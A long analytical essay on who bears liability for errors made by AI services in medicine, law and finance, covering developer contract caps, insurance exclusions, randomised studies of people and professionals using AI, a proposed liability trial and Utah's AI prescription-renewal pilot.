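Developers make one valuable promise to business customers, which is to protect them against copyright claims. If someone alleges that a model's output infringes copyright, OpenAI and Anthropic will defend a paying business customer and cover the damages, with no cap. For a list of named services, Google Cloud offers indemnities covering both generated output and Google's use of training data. But OpenAI and Anthropic exclude claims that arise because the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products, as firms that turn model output into a finished service routinely do.

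Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a similar indemnity when a patient is injured or a client loses a court case. One plausible reason is that the developer chose the training data and can assess the copyright risk, but it cannot see how a clinic will use an answer.

For most other losses, OpenAI's business agreement (May 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap liability at the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. Both exclude consequential losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

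A customer may recover nothing even for a loss below the cap, because it must first show that the developer broke a promise. OpenAI guarantees only that its services will broadly match their documentation, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that outputs are accurate, so one wrong answer about potassium probably breaches neither contract.

Customers also give indemnities to developers, and these are outside the caps. OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims related to the applications they build. If a patient won $500,000 from OpenAI over a clinic's app, OpenAI could ask the clinic to reimburse it, although courts often require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims related to data the customer supplied or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. A clinic that skipped the human review those rules require could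 therefore have to pay the damages Anthropic owes as well as its own.

Smaller vendors tend to promise less on copyright. In figures published in March 2025 by TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% guaranteed that the product would match its documentation. These percentages are not weighted by sales, so they do not show what terms the typical customer gets.

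### Following a loss up the chain

Many clinics and law firms buy AI software from a vendor that builds on a developer's model. One such vendor, IPsoft, says in its AI terms that it does not test or guarantee outputs and that customers should check them. Its indemnity also excludes copyright claims over outputs, so customers may lack protection that a developer would have given them directly.

Suppose a vendor serves 100 clinics that each pay it $30,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer $400,000 a year. Both contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees. An error causes one patient $500,000 of harm. The table compares this with a fault that harms one patient at every clinic, on the generous assumptions that each supplier has breached its contract and can pay up to its cap.

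| Who bears the loss | One patient harmed | One patient harmed at each of 100 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | $470,000 | $47 million |
| Vendor | $0 | $2.6 million |
| Developer | $30,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $50 million |

When there is a single error, the clinic's contract with the vendor keeps most of the loss from reaching the vendor or the developer. The vendor can pass the $30,000 it owes on to the developer, because that is well below the developer's cap. When the fault is widespread, the developer's cap also takes effect, and the developer pays less than 1% of the total even if its model was the cause. The vendor would owe clinics $3 million, its entire annual revenue from them, and might go bankrupt. Patients could still sue the developer directly, but under terms like OpenAI's, the developer could seek reimbursement from the vendor.

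Large buyers can negotiate better terms. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* summarises the law firm's 2026 report on suppliers to financial firms. It suggests that AI can justify stronger protection because a failure may affect many cases at once and be harder to detect. One option is a "super-cap", a higher limit for specified losses. Contracts increasingly apply a super-cap, or no cap, when a supplier breaks a ban on training models with the customer's data. A super-cap of five times annual fees would still leave the clinic in the example bearing $350,000 of a single loss.

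Pinsent Masons also warns that developers frequently disclaim liability for accuracy and that suppliers may pass those limits on to their customers. It advises financial firms to ask for their suppliers' terms with developers. If the supplier cannot get enough protection, it can take on the risk as part of its price, or the customer can allow for the risk in its own controls. A bank may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small clinic probably does not.

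### What professional indemnity insurance covers

Professional indemnity insurance is meant to cover losses like the $470,000 that remains with the clinic. Insurers base the premium on factors such as the type of work, the firm's size and its past claims. American doctors commonly buy cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, which is enough for one such patient.

Insurance can fall short when one fault affects many people at once. If 100 clinics each have their own policy, every patient in the example can be paid in full. But if one online firm treats all 100 patients under a single policy of that size, insurance pays at most $3 million of the $50 million. It may pay only $1 million if the policy treats claims with a common cause as one claim. A large AI intermediary therefore needs much more cover than a doctor does, even if its error rate is lower.

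Many policies do not mention AI, so their general wording determines whether they cover decisions that no professional made. For example, a policy for "professional services" might or might not cover a renewal that software approved on its own.

These policies usually cover claims that clients bring during the policy year, regardless of when the mistake happened. A firm that renews its policy with a new AI exclusion can therefore also lose cover for mistakes that its system has already made but that no client has discovered.

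An insurer that pays the patient can usually try to recover the money from the vendor in the clinic's place. But it has only the clinic's rights, so the vendor's $30,000 cap applies to the insurer too. Insurers that recover less from vendors have to charge clinics more.

### AI exclusions and specialist policies

Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. This insurance covers claims against a business for physical injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these claims if they arise from generative AI. Another applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third is for separate policies that cover products and completed work. Each insurer decides whether to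 use them.

The exclusions may matter less to a clinic or law firm than to an ordinary business with a chatbot, because general liability policies often exclude professional work anyway. An AI exclusion in a professional liability policy would be far more serious. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it would leave an AI intermediary with almost no useful cover.

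Specialist insurers offer some replacements. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. In an example given at the launch, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A policy that pays only after such a drop would not cover a claim from a patient harmed by one of the 5% of answers that were already expected to be wrong.

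The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, links insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Firms that want certification undergo an independent audit and technical tests, which look for problems such as invented answers and data leaks. The company has advertised cover of up to $50 million.

Developers struggle to buy enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. That year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure, to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

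### Whether insurers can act as private regulators

Insurers could make AI services safer by charging careful firms less and refusing to cover dangerous ones. Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began to study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and found that better monitoring could have prevented many injuries to patients who had stopped breathing properly. The profession adopted monitoring standards, severe injuries became rarer and premiums fell. Better equipment and training also contributed to the improvement.

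This worked because insurers had thousands of claims that doctors could study for common causes. AI insurers have far fewer, and developers often replace a model before claims about it have been settled. Past losses may therefore reveal little about the model a firm uses today. Insurers can test a system themselves, but laboratory tests do not show how often users will follow a wrong answer or how many will sue.

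The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer can protect itself by raising premiums, lowering limits or excluding a risk, all of which are usually cheaper than teaching a customer to be careful. The AI exclusions of 2026 are consistent with this view, because an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how its customers use it.

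AIUC and Armilla have a stronger incentive to inspect because they have chosen to cover the risk. Both are too new to have a claims record that could show whether the systems they assess cause fewer losses. Until they have one, insurers will probably do best at enforcing precautions that are easy to verify, which is what Shavell expected of them.

### Companies that accept liability for their AI

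The American company Digital Diagnostics has accepted liability for its AI's decisions since long before chatbots became popular. Its system, originally called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a specialist reading the images. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

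The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that a family doctor who cannot interpret the images should not be liable for the result. The doctor is still responsible for acting on it, for instance by referring a patient whose test is positive.

The trial that led to authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others, so it wrongly cleared roughly one affected patient in eight. These patients would normally still have to prove negligence or a defect to be compensated, so accepting liability does not mean paying all of them automatically.

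These figures help explain why the company could make the commitment. The task is narrow, and a specialist can check each result later, so an insurer can use a measured error rate. Digital Diagnostics also built its own system, so the firm that pays a claim can also correct the fault, and no separate developer's liability cap applies. An intermediary that uses a general-purpose model has neither advantage. Doctronic, which runs one of Utah's prescribing pilots, has nonetheless taken out malpractice cover for its AI.

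Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, which drove a car on certain motorways while the driver looked away from the road. The company accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving only while the system was on and within strict limits on speed and road type. Both companies accepted liability for a task whose boundaries they had defined.

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted this principle as policy in 2019. The AMA holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it through insurance and their contracts with users. If an organisation makes doctors use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA would hold the organisation liable. The policy is not law, and the AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from it. But it puts liability on the party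 that can correct the system, whereas the standard terms for general-purpose models put most of it on customers.

### Why refunding a fee is not compensation

Some AI service companies now offer to take responsibility for results by charging only when they achieve them. Intercom, for example, began charging 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolved. *The $6 trillion reinvention* (Kumar and Roberts, 2026), written by the chief executive and a marketing leader of the IT services company Cognizant, argues that firms like theirs should start "underwriting" outcomes, such as faster handling of insurance claims or fewer lost customers.

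Kumar and Roberts use the insurance term "underwriting", but they do not propose to compensate people whom the service harms. A provider that misses its target may lose only its fee. In the earlier example, an error caused £500,000 of harm in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a £100 review halved that risk. If the firm charges £150 a case and refunds the fee after an error, review saves it an average of 7.5 pence a case in refunds, so it has no financial reason to pay for review. If it had to compensate clients in full, review would save it an average of £250 a case.

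Payment by result can still improve performance when results are easy to measure. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use a standard economic model in which a client cannot see how hard a consultant works. The best contract combines payment for results with payment for inputs, such as hours, in the proportion

*weight on results / weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure / noise in the result measure*

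Noise here is the variance in each measure that is unrelated to the consultant's effort. If results are four times as noisy as costs, payment for results should have a quarter of the weight of payment for inputs. When both measures are noisy, a mostly fixed fee works better, because variable pay would expose the consultant to risk without rewarding effort accurately.

AI systems can record results in great detail, but Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos point out that better records do not show who caused a result. A patient's blood pressure may fall because of the right prescription, a change of diet or both. They therefore expect many contracts to keep combining fixed and result-based fees. Their evidence is a formal model and public examples, and they call the match between the two plausible support rather than proof.

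The choice of target also matters, because a firm paid for each completed renewal has a reason to approve doubtful ones. A wrong renewal may look like a success until the patient is hospitalized months later, after the clinic has paid the fee. A refund would go to the clinic as the customer, so the patient would still need a separate right to compensation.

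## Experiments with patients, clients and professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic require a professional to review some kinds of AI advice, which makes sense only if the professional improves the advice. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly in medicine, by randomly assigning who uses an AI system and how. In these experiments, members of the public often got poor help from a model that could produce the right answer, but professionals also ignored good advice or replaced it with something worse.

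### People using a chatbot alone

In the main experiment on direct access, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

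When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and were less likely to identify a relevant condition.

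Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. Even when a chatbot did mention one, many users failed to include it in their answer. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary details. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

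These models are now old. OpenAI responded that the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That may well be true, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with people using 2026 models. A higher score for the model alone would not show that its users do better, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do.

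Two Google experiments suggest that better conversations can recover some of the lost information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed them before suggesting diagnoses. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no clear difference whether clinicians had set the questions or the model chose its own.

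*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants built on the same model. One followed a structured process for preparing people for a medical appointment, and the other was a chatbot with minimal instructions. In the study of 802 American adults, participants preferred the structured assistant, as did clinicians who did not know which assistant they were rating. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so satisfied participants had not necessarily received help that clinicians rated highly.

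Neither experiment had a group without AI, so they cannot show that the better versions beat an internet search. They do show that the service built around a model can matter a great deal. That finding supports selling a finished service instead of raw access to a model, but it does not show that the seller needs a licence or has to carry liability, since Google built the improved versions itself and offered them directly to the public.

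### Advice on when to seek urgent care

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, for instance changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 51.6% of responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

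That percentage is 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the assistant made no such errors in 128 responses. The test found a serious weakness in cases where the danger lies in how the illness may develop, but it cannot show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

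The test's format also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health. They rewrote the cases in a patient's words and varied whether the model had to answer with a single letter.

| How the model received and answered the case | Correct level of urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low, four cases |
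|---|---|---|
| Original test wording, one-letter answer | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

The free answers scored much worse on emergencies, but every one of those errors was a recommendation to get same-day care, which the scoring put in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of the free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared, or asked her to check something first. A single-message test cannot measure whether she would have checked and gone to hospital.

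This ambiguity would matter in court, where a judge would have to decide whether "see a doctor today, and call an ambulance if you struggle to speak" falls below the standard of care for a patient with severe asthma. A test's error rate depends on a similar judgment, so an insurer that used that rate to set premiums would need to know how the researchers scored such answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault that is harder to attribute to the scoring. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis-line banner to people who describe suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same patient also supplied normal laboratory results. Users cannot know that adding reassuring but irrelevant information will remove a safeguard. A firm could discover this by testing the service systematically, whether or not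 it is liable.

### An AI safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of licensed clinics in Nairobi, has produced the largest body of evidence on AI delivered through clinicians. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician writes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can reject the advice.

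The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

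A randomised trial followed, which enrolled patients from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

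After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this result was also compatible with no effect. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. Michigan Public (2026) reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could suggest that fewer patients in the AI group had fared badly.

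As in the first study, experts preferred the AI group's clinical notes and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in them as more appropriate. Better notes may reflect better care, but a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record can also improve the notes without improving care. Failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers.

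An intermediary may have to do a lot of work before a model becomes useful. Clinicians at Penda had to request advice from an earlier version of the tool, and used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically, adjusted the threshold for red alerts to stop clinicians from ignoring them, and coached its staff. The reduction in errors grew after the coaching began. A developer that only sells access to its model would struggle to do the same, because it has no authority over the clinicians.

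### Advice that a physician must approve

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) reports Google's test of guardrailed-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text without giving individual medical advice. The system then drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, which a primary care physician can edit and must approve before anything goes to the patient. The physician remains accountable for the decision.

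The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a separate group of physicians took histories under the same restrictions and also passed their drafts to a supervising physician. The AI system collected information better and wrote better drafts than either group, and the final decisions were better too. But the human groups were not used to interviewing patients without giving advice, and the researchers acknowledged that the test probably understated their ability. The test mainly compared ways of preparing a case, so it is better evidence about who should take the history than about how many errors a physician's approval prevents.

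Google later tried its history-taking AI with 98 real patients at one hospital, without a comparison group. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With only 98 patients, zero stops is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

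### When human review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer but can also replace a right one. Let *q* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is

*q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × c*

Review raises accuracy only if *c / f* is greater than *q / (1 − q)*. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). If the AI is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), review raises accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to just under 93%. The earlier economic example, in which professional review halved the risk of harm, assumed that reviewers never spoil a right answer.

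Doctors spoiled or ignored right answers in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty American physicians worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only their usual references. The groups scored 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Bean and colleagues mention a similar result in radiology, where AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays and the AI alone did better than radiologists with or without it.

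*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

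The red alerts in Agweyu and colleagues' trial suggest that clinicians also disregard good AI advice in real clinics. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Penda added no incentive to follow the advice, so the trial cannot show whether a firm that faced larger claims would have made its clinicians take the advice more seriously.

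Reviewers can also trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong. Reviewers who rely on the AI this much add little protection when it makes a mistake, although the firm can still show that someone signed off on every file.

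Other trials have found more benefit from collaboration with AI. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested how physicians chose treatments and tests, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. AI can also greatly help people with some training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of the AI group's leading diagnoses were correct, against 32.4% in the control group. Unlike the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment, these students had enough medical knowledge to understand the case and judge the answer.

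More capable AI makes it harder for a reviewer to add value, at least on difficult diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026)). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

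When an AI is 83% accurate, a reviewer has to correct its wrong answers at almost five times the rate at which she spoils its right ones, or accuracy will fall. Physicians who are right in 36% of such cases would probably struggle to do that. However, the study compared AI with doctors working separately, so it did not measure how well they would have done together. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, noted that the doctors were also generalists, whereas specialists or teams normally handle such cases. A specialist firm that delivers AI services could employ better reviewers than the doctors in the study.

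A reviewer can also save lives while lowering overall accuracy, if she prevents deadly mistakes and adds minor ones. A clinic might therefore ask her to check only for a few dangerous errors, such as renewing lisinopril despite high potassium, and otherwise leave the AI's answer alone. Rates of agreement between physicians and AI, like those from Utah's prescribing pilots, do not show which was right when they disagreed.

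Liability could make reviewers either more careful or more deferential. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the recommendation than for rejecting it. A doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to accept such a recommendation even when she doubts it.

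### What simulated cases leave out

Most of these experiments used written cases, and someone with medical knowledge had usually chosen which facts to include. Choosing those facts is a large part of a doctor's work. Real patients forget what they take, misunderstand questions, or do not mention a symptom because they think it is unrelated. In the lisinopril example, the dangerous potassium result may be in another hospital's records, and a written case that includes it removes the main problem, which is finding it.

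Cases from medical journals also have confirmed diagnoses, and editors choose them because they are unusual. In a real clinic, many patients have symptoms that are never explained and go away without treatment. An AI system that excels at rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the Microsoft study estimated the cost of tests but did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is planning research in a Boston hospital.

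Doctors, too, behave differently in simulations. They cannot examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait a day to see whether the symptoms change, and they know that a mistake will not hurt anyone or get them sued. Simulated cases are therefore least informative about the effects of liability.

### Legal work and financial guidance

Experiments in law have mostly involved students doing tasks for a grade or payment. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 law students four drafting and research tasks and randomly assigned which ones they could do with GPT-4. The students worked considerably faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

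A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) by Schwarcz and colleagues, had 127 students complete six tasks, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, and some with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves real legal sources. Both tools improved quality and speed. But o1-preview also increased the number of invented facts or cases, while Vincent AI kept it about the same as without AI. The invented citations that courts have punished are therefore partly a product design problem, and a law firm can reduce them by choosing a suitable tool.

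Lawyers may face the same problem as doctors when they work with a strong model. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), Choi and Schwarcz compared law students' exam answers with and without GPT-4. Weak students improved greatly with it, while the best students did worse. Given carefully written instructions, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the average student who used it. However, an exam supplies the facts, while a client contesting an eviction may not know which of her letters matter.

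The public's willingness to follow advice is a poor guide to its quality. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on advice from a language model than from a lawyer. The researchers did not test whether people who acted on the advice would have won their cases.

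In the most informative experiment on financial guidance, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people discuss investments with AI advisers. The AI was often as good as a human adviser at finding out what people wanted, but had trouble when a person's wishes conflicted. If it misunderstood someone's preferences, it could steer them towards unsuitable investments. Participants also trusted an extroverted AI adviser more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice.

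Tests without participants reveal simpler errors. In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law and other consumer matters to six AI tools. In one, it asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The allowance for these tax-free accounts was actually £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the mistake. An investor who followed such advice could break the tax rules.

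These findings, like Tan and colleagues' uncorrelated ratings, suggest that clients often cannot tell good advice from bad. If so, competition for satisfied customers will do little to improve quality, and surveys of consumer trust will not reveal the problem. This strengthens the case for an outside check, which could be a liable firm or a regulator that tests the AI directly.

### A trial that varies liability

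None of these experiments changed who would pay for a mistake. Penda's clinics were responsible for their patients whether or not a clinician had the tool, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' study had no real illness for anyone to be responsible for. The experiments can show that an interview works better than an open chat, or that doctors ignore good advice, but not whether a liable firm would conduct better interviews or train its doctors to follow good advice.

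A small laboratory trial could begin to answer this. Researchers would give several hundred doctors the same set of AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and randomly vary how much money each doctor lost for an error that reached the patient. They could measure how often doctors corrected the AI's mistakes and how often they replaced its correct recommendations with wrong ones. Larger penalties might increase both, in which case liability would make doctors override the AI more often without making them more accurate.

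A field trial would need real firms. Suppose 270 clinics renew prescriptions with the same model version, and each clinic decides how to staff and check its service. An independent fund compensates every injured patient in full, so no patient loses protection by taking part. The trial randomly varies who has to repay the fund.

| Group | Who repays the fund | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
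| No repayment | Nobody | The quality of care when errors cost the clinic nothing |
| Liable clinic | The clinic, from its own money up to a fixed limit | Whether liability improves checking |
| Insured clinic | An insurer that inspects the clinic and sets its premium | Whether insurance weakens the incentive or improves supervision |

In the first group, the fund would have to indemnify clinics against ordinary negligence claims, because patients could still sue. Professional discipline would continue in all three groups, so the trial would measure the effect of financial liability alone. The researchers would also have to check that clinics understood the rules, since doctors in earlier studies often did not know their state's law.

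Serious harm is too rare to be the main outcome. Instead, researchers could send fictional patients with dangerous laboratory results and count how many received a renewal, with clinics agreeing in advance to such tests but not knowing when they would happen. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of dangerous cases missed in two groups, the usual number of test cases needed in each group is about

*7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

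To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% at the conventional 5% level of significance, a trial would need about 900 cases in each group. Cases from the same clinic tend to have similar results, so the number has to be higher. With 20 cases per clinic and a modest correlation of 0.05 between results within a clinic, each group would need about 1,760 cases, or 88 clinics. That is feasible for a large insurer or health system, unlike a trial with 139,000 patients.

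The researchers should also count the safe renewals that clinics refused and the unnecessary blood tests, and record waiting times and prices. A clinic could avoid every dangerous renewal by refusing all renewals, and in the US military health system, liability led to more testing without visible benefit to patients.

Researchers could vary redress separately, among patients instead of clinics. Half of the patients would receive the name of the responsible company, a one-page claim form, and an independent decision on any claim within 30 days. The others would receive the usual notice about complaints. Researchers could then review a random sample of records from both groups to estimate how many injured patients never claimed, and whether the simpler process changed that.

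Because the model is kept fixed, the trial cannot show whether liability would lead the developer to improve it. There are too few leading developers to randomise, but another trial could randomise the tasks for which one developer is liable. The developer might repay the fund for errors with a randomly chosen half of the drug classes, and researchers would compare how much the model improved on each half over a year. General improvements to the model would benefit both halves and make the effect of liability look smaller than it was.

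## The AI prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah is running the best-documented test of AI prescribing in ordinary care, although it is not a randomised trial. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, operates a regulatory sandbox and publishes much of the paperwork. The office made its first agreement on prescription renewals with Doctronic, which already offered a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39.

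### What the AI may renew

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. The contract lets Doctronic's AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew anything outside a list of about 190 medicines. The list includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and lisinopril, but no controlled substances.

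A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to her identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician licensed in Utah takes over.
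4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the blood tests that her drug requires.
5. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees a notice that an AI system produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

The patient on lisinopril from the earlier example could use this service. Surescripts would confirm her medication and dose but would not show her potassium level. She might truthfully tell the AI that she had a blood test last month without knowing that the result was dangerous.

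### Three phases of physician review

Doctronic's proposal, which forms Schedule B of the agreement, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but Schedule B requires it to check every case.

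Schedule B lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) later added the condition that the AI has to show "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin, but did not define this with a number.

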